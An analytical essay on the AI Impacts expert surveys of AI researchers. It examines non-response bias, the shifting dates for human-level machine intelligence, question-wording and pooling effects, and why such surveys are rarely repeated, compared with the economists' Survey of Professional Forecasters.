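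Researchers' opinions about how AI will affect society have been much steadier than their predicted dates for HLMI. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, after rising from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. The most widespread worry in 2023 and 2024 was the spread of false information, which 86% and then 83% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

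Respondents have also stayed divided over how fast AI should advance. AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2023, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. In 2024, 34% chose each. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

### The question about extinction

Most criticism of the survey concerns its results on human extinction, which it covers with two kinds of question. In the first, respondents assume that HLMI will exist, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

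For the second kind, each person gets one of three versions. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covers only cases in which people fail to control advanced AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years. In 2023 the median was 10% for the version about control and 5% for each of the other two.

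Taken literally, these medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the two groups' answers differed less than the medians suggest. On the general version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% on the control version. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them give 10% or more.

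The same jump makes the 2024 increase in researchers' worry look larger than it was. Portfolio reports that the median for the general version doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%.

The median also hides how much respondents disagree. The middle 90% of respondents' answers to the general version in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Respondents may not all have had extinction in mind. Some wrote in other kinds of catastrophe, and Grace thinks that little of the probability may have been meant for literal extinction.

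### Do worried researchers answer more often?

In January 2024, a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI's risks, so may never have opened the questionnaire, and would have answered it differently. If so, the published figures overstate how worried the field is, an example of non-response bias. The response rate was low enough that this bias could be large, but that doesn't prove it exists.

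Grace replies that a rate of 15% is normal. A 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fell as mailing lists grew, to around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. She adds that O'Donovan and colleagues reached only 4% in their survey of AI researchers. Her reply doesn't answer the objection, because a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. The checks that AI Impacts made on the 2023 wave are more relevant.

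One check was whether people left when they reached the questions about risk. Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In the worst case Grace considers, the 5% who left were the least worried of all, and the 5% who skipped the later extinction question were the least worried of those remaining. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still a probability of 5%. Another 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

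The argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. If everyone who dropped out was less worried than everyone who finished, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers. That assumption is extreme, but dropout alone could have skewed the 2022 result far more than the 2023 result.

AI Impacts also looked up the demographics of many people who had not responded. Most groups had responded at similar rates, with two main exceptions. Women were about 66% as likely to respond as researchers overall and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about a tenth of the people invited were women, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People with a first degree from an Asian university were 84% as likely to respond. They expected HLMI earlier and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment,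 so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results slightly more alarming, the opposite of what the critics suspect. Zhang and colleagues also found that this group responded less in 2019.

However, demographic checks can't detect whether response rates within a group varied with opinion. If, among male American academics, the worried ones answered twice as often as the rest, the sample could still have the right proportions of men, Americans and academics.

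A third check addresses the objection more directly. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs, so roughly that share at most could have come from the small community that works on extinction risk from AI. Grace also looked separately at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These people are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, so committed activists can't explain the 5% median.

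Removing the most interested respondents from the sample doesn't correct for the absence of sceptics who saw an invitation about "the future of AI progress", guessed what kind of survey it was and deleted it. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who hadn't taken part a link where they could explain why. Twelve of the thousands of non-respondents did, too few to estimate anything, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

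A short calculation shows how large the bias would have to be. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. They were 15% of the people AI Impacts had reached. If a share x of the other 85% would have said the same, then the share among everyone is

0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85x.

This equals one half when x is about 0.49. So the median for the whole group would drop below 5% if nonrespondents were only nine or ten percentage points less likely than respondents to give such an answer. The checks can't exclude a difference of that size.

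Non-response bias would have to be far larger to make serious concern rare. For the overall share to fall to one quarter, only 19% of non-respondents could give extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, a third of the rate among respondents. If the two groups differed that much, we would expect more people to have left the survey when the subject came up, or people who had hardly thought about it to have given much lower answers. A smaller bias could change the exact median of 5%, but a substantial share of AI researchers probably do see a real chance of catastrophe.

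When Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, 20% of those invited took part, and the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts found a median of 5% at the same two venues in 2016 and 2022. The difference would be consistent with AI Impacts attracting somewhat more worried people. But the 2019 questionnaire differed in other ways, including an easier definition of HLMI for most respondents, so the comparison can't show whether it did.

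Grace suggests paying some randomly chosen people much more than $50 as a better test. The higher payment should bring in researchers who would otherwise have declined. If they answered like everyone else, the sceptics' case would be much weaker. If they were less alarmed, AI Impacts could estimate how far off its results are.

### Could the new venues explain the 13-year shift?

The largest change in the HLMI date came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when it moved from 2060 to 2047. In that interval, ChatGPT came out, two open letters about AI safety drew wide attention, and governments began to discuss regulation. But AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six and from about 4,300 invitations to 20,066. If authors at the four new venues expected HLMI sooner than those at the original two, the date could have moved even if opinion in the field had not changed.

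Grace and colleagues checked whether the new venues had caused the shift by looking separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. This group made up 58% of the sample, about 1,600 people, more than twice as many as answered in 2022. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, but should have stayed close to the 2022 date if the new venues were the cause.

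The 2024 wave supports the same conclusion. AI Impacts used the same six venues as in 2023, and the HLMI date still moved from 2047 to 2042. A one-time change in the sample might explain the earlier move but not this one.

The shift is also too large to come from the mix of question formats. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away, and those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Both are shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so no mix of the two groups could have produced the 2022 result. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who got the fixed-probability format and found that chance alone would very rarely produce one so large (p = 0.0001).

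The team changed how it handled answers that HLMI will never arrive between the two waves. For 2022 it replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent had named, and for 2023 with 100 million years. That change should, if anything, have made the 2023 date later, so it can't explain why the date moved earlier.

Another selection effect is harder to rule out. The public debate about AI had become much louder by October 2023, which may have made researchers who expect rapid progress more likely to respond. Comparing the old venues with the new ones wouldn't reveal this, because it could have happened at both. The answers about risk offer an indirect test. The debate was largely about danger, so the people it prompted to respond should have been more worried than average, which would have raised the estimates of risk. Instead, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell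 from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. An influx of enthusiasts could explain both these declines and the earlier HLMI date, although the mean probability of extremely good outcomes didn't rise.

The most likely explanation is that opinion among authors at these venues really did move towards earlier dates. This could have happened without many individuals changing their minds, because each wave has a fresh sample and many authors in a fast-growing field are newcomers, who may expect HLMI sooner than the people they replace. To find out how much individuals changed their minds, researchers would need to follow up with the 2022 respondents, as Zhang and colleagues did with earlier respondents in 2019.

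## Why do wording and calculation move the answer by decades?

Within one wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the date depends heavily on which version of the question respondents got and how their answers are combined. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task (HLMI) by 2042 and every occupation (FAOL) by 2098. In 2023, respondents asked for a year and those asked for a probability gave HLMI dates 17 years apart. Adamczewski's method of combining the 2023 answers moved the headline date from 2047 to 2073.

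### Every task or every occupation

The 56-year gap between the 2024 dates is surprising because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the definitions and how the questions were asked may each explain part of the gap.

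The gap already appears in the raw answers. The table shows the median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulated. The first three rows come from respondents who named years, and the last three come from those who named probabilities.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
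| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The averaged forecasts differ much less about an early arrival. They reach a 10% chance in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% point. The median answers at 10% are more than ten years apart, but the averages are closer because a minority of respondents expect FAOL soon. A government preparing for early arrival would get a fairly similar warning from either question.

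The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has shrunk in years, but the forecast wait for FAOL went from 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016 to 4.1 times as long in 2024.

Grace and colleagues list several possible causes of the gap. One is that only the HLMI question was preceded by an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people estimating FAOL could allow for wars or other disasters that stop research. On average, respondents gave HLMI an 18.3% chance within ten years and FAOL a 6.0% chance. If the two events were the same and only the instruction separated the answers, respondents would have to believe there is about a 67% chance that a disaster stops research within the decade. Hardly any AI researchers can believe that, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

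Grace and colleagues also suspect, from testing the questions, that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Slow progress in robotics would then delay FAOL but not HLMI. Other answers in the survey count against this. Respondents to the FAOL questions had to name an existing job they expected to be among the last machines could take over. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). Most of these are mental work. Respondents also put a 50% chance on a machine installing the wiring in a new house within 17 years, seven years before their date for HLMI.

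A third suggestion is that people answering about FAOL are thinking of adoption rather than feasibility. If so, they should give late dates for single occupations too. But the median respondent gave a 90% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job within 50 years, and only a 10% chance of FAOL in the same period. This isn't a clean test, because shops might adopt machines unusually quickly, but it suggests that the word "all" delays the date more than the word "occupation" does.

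An explanation based on question order fits the evidence better. Before answering FAOL, respondents estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They then name a job they expect to be among the last automated and estimate a date for it. Someone who has just estimated a date for the hardest job they can think of has little reason to give an earlier one for all jobs. HLMI has no such lead-in, and people seem to answer it without considering the hardest tasks. In 2023, other respondents put the 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics 27 years away, three years later than the date for HLMI. HLMI includes that task, so its date should be at least as late. Only about 250 people estimated each task, though, so chance could account for the three-year gap.

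The HLMI date is probably too early by the respondents' own standards, and much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates may exist because only the FAOL question prompts people to think about hard cases. AI Impacts could test this by asking one random group the FAOL question without the questions that normally come before it, and another group the HLMI question after a list of difficult tasks.

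Grace and colleagues also derived a date without asking for one. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. For someone who has worked for T years and answers f, progress at a constant pace leaves

T(1 − f)/f

years to go. A person with five years in the field who thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance gets 20 years. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. That is only weak support for the HLMI date, because human-level performance in one research area is a much lower bar than every task.

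### Naming a year or naming a probability

The raw answers also differed by question format. People who named years typically put the 50% date for HLMI 20 years away, while those who named probabilities typically gave it a 30% chance at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40. After curve fitting and averaging, the two groups' 50% dates were 2040 and 2057. That 17-year gap is slightly larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues attribute to framing within a single definition.

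Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears for ordinary jobs. For retail salespeople, the median answer among people who gave probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those who named a year, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey gives them equal weight, and the published 2047 combines the answers of two groups who disagree. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates. Their 50% date of 2040 would probably have been later if they had asked for probabilities, which is another reason not to compare it directly with later surveys.

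The cause of the difference isn't established either, but both formats contain hints. Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely implies that such a year exists. Listing 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that these are the periods worth considering, and a cautious person can give low probabilities for all three. Hints like these can have very large effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) in which college graduates who first saw example odds for rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than the others did. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible.

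### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts combines the two formats by turning each person's three pairs of year and probability, (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), into a curve. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. Its density at t years from now is

t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k),

where the denominator makes the total probability equal 1. If F(t) is the resulting probability that the event has happened by year t, the software chooses k and θ to make

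(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible. The team then averages everyone's F(t) year by year, and the group's 50% date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Adamczewski objects that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. In more than 15% of cases the fit is extremely poor, and in some it matches two of the answers but misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 7,000 to 1. The mistake adds little to the squared error, which counts a ten-point miss near certainty the same as one around 50%. Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalises such misses more heavily, and then a more flexible type of curve that always passes through all three points.

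Neither change made much difference to the group's forecast, so the choice of curve doesn't explain why the forecast date can shift by decades. Adamczewski thinks the changes may have had little effect because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he doesn't fully understand why the systematic errors matter so little.

### Three ways to average three people

Pooling can matter far more. Suppose three people put their 50% dates for HLMI at 5, 20 and 100 years from now, and each thinks that the chance of its arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, is constant. (This is a gamma distribution with k = 1.) A person whose 50% date is m years away then gives a probability of

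1 − 2^(−t/m)

that HLMI arrives within t years. The yearly chances are about 12.9%, 3.4% and 0.7%.

The mean of the three dates is (5 + 20 + 100)/3, or about 42 years. The median is 20 years. AI Impacts' method averages the probabilities instead of the dates. The three people give probabilities of 92%, 46% and 12% for arrival within 18 years, which average 50%, so the group's 50% date is about 18 years away. All three figures are correct summaries of the same opinions, yet the largest is more than twice the smallest.

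The mean of the dates is the least useful summary because one extreme answer can dominate it. If the most sceptical person says 1,000 years instead of 100, the mean jumps from 42 years to 342, while the averaged curve reaches 50% after 22 years instead of 18. Even if that person says "never", the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 23 years. In the raw FAOL data, the mean of the 50% dates is 784,000 years away and the median is 70. AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years, and three such answers among the 390 or so people who named years would be enough to produce that mean.

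The choice between the median and the averaged curve mainly affects how uncertain the group appears. In the example, the median curve is the middle person's, which reaches 10% after 3 years and 90% after 66. The averaged curve reaches 10% after about 2 years and 90% only after about 175, because it includes the disagreement among the three people as well as each person's own uncertainty. In every question Adamczewski plotted, the median curve also starts below the average and later overtakes it, which makes it look more confident.

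Statisticians have proposed other methods, including a prominent one that averages the odds geometrically, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 1% and another 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average hardly changes, at 5.05%, while the geometric method falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity is attractive if the person who said 0.1% has good reasons, but much less so if they are overconfident. Adamczewski couldn't apply the method directly to the survey, because many people's curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the result. When he capped the extreme values, he found that the ordinary average roughly matches a geometric average that treats every probability below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. Treating answers this way discards a lot of information,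 since the survey had specifically asked people about 10% and 90% chances.

No average describes a typical opinion on FAOL. For the years 2080 and 2100, respondents form large clusters near 0% and 100%, so an average close to 50% matches hardly anyone's answer. This split also flattens the averaged curve, which in Adamczewski's recalculation takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 733 to reach 80%. The curve is so flat around its middle that changing the average probability by one percentage point moves the 50% date by roughly two years or more. This partly explains why FAOL dates have jumped by decades between survey waves.

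### One headline from two questions

Adamczewski recommends combining HLMI and FAOL, since he regards them as two ways of asking about the same event. He gives the two sets of answers equal weight, uses the flexible curves and takes the median. The table compares his result for 2023 with the original method. (His recalculation puts the FAOL date at 2110 rather than the published 2116.)

| | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
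|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date in his version is 26 years later than the usual headline. Nearly all of that difference comes from including FAOL, because his other changes barely move the 50% date for each separate question. Switching to the median mostly narrows the range. He is least sure of this change, with "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

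His main argument for combining them is that readers often report only one of the two results. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six reported only HLMI and one reported both. Readers of these articles would probably not learn that the same researchers had also given a date around 2116 for FAOL.

A single figure would make that kind of selection harder. But if the HLMI date is too early because people overlook hard tasks, combining it with FAOL averages a flawed measurement with a better one instead of correcting it. It also hides the gap that shows something is wrong. It seems better to publish both dates side by side and follow Adamczewski's other main recommendation, to show how far respondents disagree. In his combined version, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from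 1% to 60%. The published charts instead show a narrow 95% confidence band, which only indicates how precisely the survey measured the average. The band narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more. Other surveys have reporting problems too. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* argued that the announcement misreported the panel's answers about slow, moderate and rapid progress.

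### Is the trend more reliable than the dates?

If a question's wording makes every respondent's date 20 years too late in every wave of a survey, the change between waves is still correct.

The same applies to the calculation, within limits. If all three people in the example halve their waits, to 2.5, 10 and 50 years, then all three summaries halve: the mean to about 21 years, the median to 10 and the averaged curve's date to about 9. But if only the most sceptical person changes, from 100 years to 50, the mean falls from 42 to 25, the averaged curve's date falls from 18 to 16, and the median stays the same. Using the same method each time will often show the direction of a change correctly, but the size of the change depends on the method.

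Since 2022 the dates from both questions have moved in the same direction, earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, but by such different amounts that AI Impacts announced the 2023 change as a drop of "1-5 decades". Among people who named years, the 2023 change was statistically significant for both FAOL (p = 0.0052) and HLMI. Sarma and colleagues call the direction robust and the exact dates highly sensitive to definitions and methods. Their claim about direction is fair for recent years but not for the whole series. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date barely moved while the FAOL date moved much later, so the apparent trend depended on which fixed wording a reader followed.

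People may also understand the same wording differently from one survey to the next. In 2016, "unaided machines" that do "every task" may have suggested robots in factories and kitchens. After ChatGPT, many respondents probably pictured a language model and may have taken "every task" to mean every task done at a computer. The HLMI date would then move earlier even if nobody had changed their mind about when any particular advance would happen.

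Questions about specific achievements are a useful comparison because they leave less room for reinterpretation. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. This gap is weaker evidence that the meaning of HLMI had changed than it looks, because the tasks were much closer to begin with. Only two of the 32 had 50% dates more than ten years away in 2023, so the average wait for all 32 can't have been much above ten years. Counting the time that passed between the surveys, the average wait fell by at least a sixth for the tasks and a little over a third for HLMI, so the two changes may not have been so different in proportion.

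The forecasts for specific occupations are better evidence that opinion really changed. The dates for all four named occupations moved earlier, though a truck driver's job meant much the same in 2023 as in 2022. The wait for FAOL also fell by about the same proportion as the wait for HLMI, even though respondents to the FAOL question had just been thinking about specific jobs. Neither result can easily be explained by respondents reading "every task" differently.

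The comparison with 2016 is less reliable, because since then the HLMI date has moved earlier while most dates for specific tasks and jobs have not. A change in how respondents understand HLMI could explain part of that difference. AI Impacts could test this by describing the same few hypothetical systems in every survey, such as one that does all office work but can't cook a meal, and asking whether each would count as HLMI.

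## Why are so few surveys repeated?

No published study appears to have measured why researchers run most of these surveys only once, and those who ran one-off surveys don't seem to have explained it. The best evidence comes from Katja Grace, who has led all four waves of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI and has described what a wave involves, and from the history of an American survey of economic forecasters, which its sponsors closed in 1990 and a central bank revived. Many of the difficulties of repeating a survey are well documented, but it is nearly always an inference that a particular difficulty stopped anyone from repeating an AI survey.

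### Labour

A large survey takes a lot of work. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, registered their analysis plan in advance and got approval from a university ethics committee. They looked for authors' email addresses in the listed papers, then in other papers and elsewhere. They piloted the survey on two groups, each 5% of the list, then invited everyone else and sent four reminders in the next eight days. Afterward they had to clean the answers, for example where people asked for a number of years had typed a calendar year such as 2033.

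Repeating a survey means redoing much of the work. Researchers can reuse the questions, but they need a new mailing list each time because each wave goes to the people who published in the previous year.

Paying respondents is also a chore. In 2023 the team sent most of the rewards through an outside firm, which couldn't pay some people at all and in some countries offered only donations to charity. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace calls having to send $50 to 2,000 people, across many countries and banking systems, a "miserable downside" of paying them.

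Analysis can also be slow. The 2024 results took 21 months to appear. AI Impacts had published the first 2023 results much faster from a very similar questionnaire, so the delay was most likely because too few people had time for the work. In the July forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for a survey from 2024 or 2025 because the earlier ones were "a few years old". AI Impacts had by then held suitable answers for seven months without publishing them.

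AI Impacts' website lists no survey wave after 2024. A small team still working on one wave will struggle to start the next, but AI Impacts doesn't say that this is why it lists none for 2025.

### Money

AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published the full cost of any wave, but at $50 per respondent, payments would have come to $138,900 for 2,778 people in 2023 and $102,600 for 2,052 people in 2024. A reader of Grace's post about the 2023 results estimated $138,000 and doubted that a survey with such a low response rate was worth it. Another reader pointed out that an in-depth project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities reportedly costs $70,000 to $100,000 on average, so the survey is expensive by comparison but not extraordinarily so.

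Grace writes in the FAQ that it has been easy to find funding for this kind of work. This is the most direct evidence on funding, but she was answering the suspicion that the team might slant the survey to please its funders. She was also describing only one team, which did get funded, so her account would not include researchers who planned a second round and failed to fund it.

In the discussion under Grace's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the cost is easy to justify because policy decisions worth trillions of dollars depend on these questions. He added that missing respondents are less of a problem for measuring changes in opinion than for estimating opinion at one time, because errors that stay constant between waves cancel out, as does a constant bias in wording. If he is right, a second wave is especially worth paying for, because it makes the first comparison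 possible.

A standing panel needs a larger commitment. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the Forecasting Research Institute to create a panel of AI experts. That is about $535,000 a year, nearly four times the Expert Survey's payments to respondents in 2023. The sums aren't directly comparable, because the survey figure leaves out staff and the grant may not be the panel's only income. But a funder can pay for a survey one wave at a time, while a panel is of little use unless someone pays for several rounds.

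Money is probably a serious obstacle for panels and a smaller one for surveys of published authors. Organisers also can't easily replace reminders and other persuasion with higher payments. In the 2023 pilot, people offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, but the $100 Grace offered the year before had "if anything" lowered the response rate.

### Tired respondents and outdated questions

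Researchers may be tired of being surveyed, but this is inferred from a fall in participation in the Expert Survey between 2023 and 2024. An author who publishes at NeurIPS every year could have received three invitations in 30 months. However, the mistaken invitations in 2024 make the two years' participation rates hard to compare.

Other teams also want researchers' time, often to ask about things other than dates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of AI risks and chose the three areas that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If each team designs its own questionnaire, researchers can spend many hours answering surveys without contributing to any repeated survey.

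The Expert Survey still includes tasks that AI may already be able to do because of a documented conflict between keeping questions up to date and keeping them comparable across surveys. Replacing such a task makes the questionnaire more sensible but ends the series of comparable answers for that task.

AI progress can even make a question out of date while a survey is still open. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast results on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. The question was about the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result for a preview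 of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who answered after that date could use evidence that earlier respondents didn't have.

This problem only weakly explains why the main question about transformative AI is so rarely repeated. HLMI has not arrived, so the question is still meaningful, and organisers could keep it while replacing the tasks around it.

### Company researchers who stop publishing

Two studies found that companies' share of conference papers has fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the percentage of empirical papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author rose overall between 2014 and 2024, but peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since dropped notably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding declined after 2020. It suggests that companies are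 moving to quicker and cheaper ways of releasing their research rather than doing less of it.

The company researchers who still publish may not be typical of their colleagues either. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, what remains of industry's conference work may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. Christiano also noted that academics were about 1.5 times as likely as people in industry to answer the 2023 survey. If a quarter of the people invited worked in industry, that difference would reduce their share of the respondents to about 18%.

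Recruiting survey respondents from lists of published authors becomes a bigger problem as companies keep more of their work private. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Author lists would then be most likely to miss the people who have seen the most capable systems.

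It is uncertain how much this has affected the forecasts. Academics were the more sceptical group in those interviews. If they also expect HLMI later than company researchers do, the loss of company authors should have pushed the survey's forecast date later. The date moved earlier after 2022, so in that case the loss can't explain the move and may have hidden part of it.

That this problem discourages repeat surveys is again an inference, but it does leave organisers with an awkward choice. If they keep using the same venues, the people they reach will change as companies withdraw. If they recruit company staff another way, they can't tell whether a new forecast date reflects new opinions or new respondents. The second option would also take more work, because there is no public list of company researchers comparable to a conference programme.

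### Forecasts without scores, surveys without credit

Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so the field can't use them to judge forecasters' calibration. Even an AI researcher who has given a date for HLMI in every wave has never learned whether any of those answers was accurate. Respondents may plausibly lose interest when they get no feedback, but no survey has asked them about this.

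Even the more specific questions are hard to score. In the Expert Survey, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. This definition suits a question about technical possibility, but another reader of Grace's post complained that it allows a forecast to be proved too late and never too early. A demonstration before the forecast date shows that the forecast was too late, but if the date passes without one, the forecaster can say that a laboratory could have done it but didn't try.

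A related suggestion is that academics get little credit for running the same survey twice, but the evidence for this is mixed. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both the 2016 wave and the 2023 wave, which AI Impacts calls a "rerun". Grace reports that the 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. So a repeated survey can attract readers and pass peer review.

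But the article on the 2023 wave came out two years after the fieldwork, and Grace describes journal publication in general as costly and slow. The reader who questioned the survey's cost also mentioned that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60%. Few large surveys of AI researchers come close to that, so a journal with such a rule would reject most of them, whether new or repeated. A young academic who needs publications soon may well do better with a new question, but that too is inferred.

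### How economists kept a survey going

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts for the American economy every quarter since the end of 1968, about 230 rounds so far. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional bank in the American central banking system, has owned the survey since 1990, and its *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page shows that the survey was still running in 2026.

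According to *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019), staff send out the questionnaire as soon as the government has published its figure for the previous quarter's economic output, and forecasters have just over a week to reply. The results generally come out within days of the deadline. The main questions cover the current quarter and the next four, so the first outcomes are known within months. A forecaster who predicts next quarter's growth in every round for ten years can compare 40 forecasts with the results, whereas the HLMI question will have only one result, at an unknown date.

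The Survey of Professional Forecasters has a small panel. In one survey described by Croushore (1993), it had 36 members, of whom 13 worked for Wall Street firms, eight for banks and only three for university research centres. All of them made forecasts as part of their jobs, so they could mostly report numbers they already had. AI researchers don't forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a living and usually have to come up with a date on the spot.

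The survey keeps these economists' forecasts anonymous, so public recognition can't be what brings them back. Researchers can follow each person's record through a code number, but panelists can't claim credit for good forecasts or be blamed for bad ones. They may therefore take part more because they already have a forecast ready than because they will receive a score. Scores matter more to the survey's users, who can use them to judge how far to trust it.

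Even with these advantages, the survey closed once. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, founded it, and the economist Victor Zarnowitz promoted it and studied its results. It had more than 50 participants a quarter in its first years but fewer than 20 by 1988. By early 1990 the sponsors had lost interest, Zarnowitz had retired from academia and the survey had ended. People involved in this survey, unlike those involved in the AI surveys, have written down why it stopped.

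The survey survived because Dean Croushore, then an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, had just relied on its data for a research project. He contacted Zarnowitz and the NBER, and the Philadelphia Fed's *Acknowledgments* credit Zarnowitz with encouraging the bank to take over. The bank dates its ownership from the second quarter of 1990, but Croushore and a colleague filled in that quarter afterwards by asking forecasters for printed copies of the forecasts they had made at the time. They also invited new people, which brought the panel back above 30.

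The Philadelphia Fed needed forecasts because monetary policy takes at least six months to affect the economy, and it wanted to continue the survey's record of expected inflation. The survey also no longer depended on one enthusiast. When Croushore left in 2003, his colleague Tom Stark kept it running.

| | Survey of Professional Forecasters | Expert Survey on Progress in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A regional central bank since 1990 | A research project led by one person |
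| Respondents | A standing panel of people who forecast for a living | Everyone reachable who published at certain venues the year before |
| Rounds | Every quarter since late 1968 | 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Wait for results | Days | Under three months for 2023, 21 months for 2024 |
| First outcomes known | Within months | Unknown for HLMI |
| Questions | Added and dropped over time, with every change documented | Almost unchanged, with some additions |

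Some of these differences come from the subject, since organisers can't make a question about HLMI resolve in three months. Others come from choices that organisers could make differently. AI surveys can include questions about the coming year, use a standing panel and publish on a fixed schedule, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has adopted much of this approach.

The economists' survey also suggests a compromise on wording. It began in 1968 with ten variables and had 27 by 1993, after dropping four and replacing one measure of national output with another. Economists can still use the series because the organisers recorded each change and kept asking the central questions. AI surveys would need to replace questions more often, because economists can forecast output again every quarter, but there is no reason to keep forecasting when AI will master a task after it has done so.

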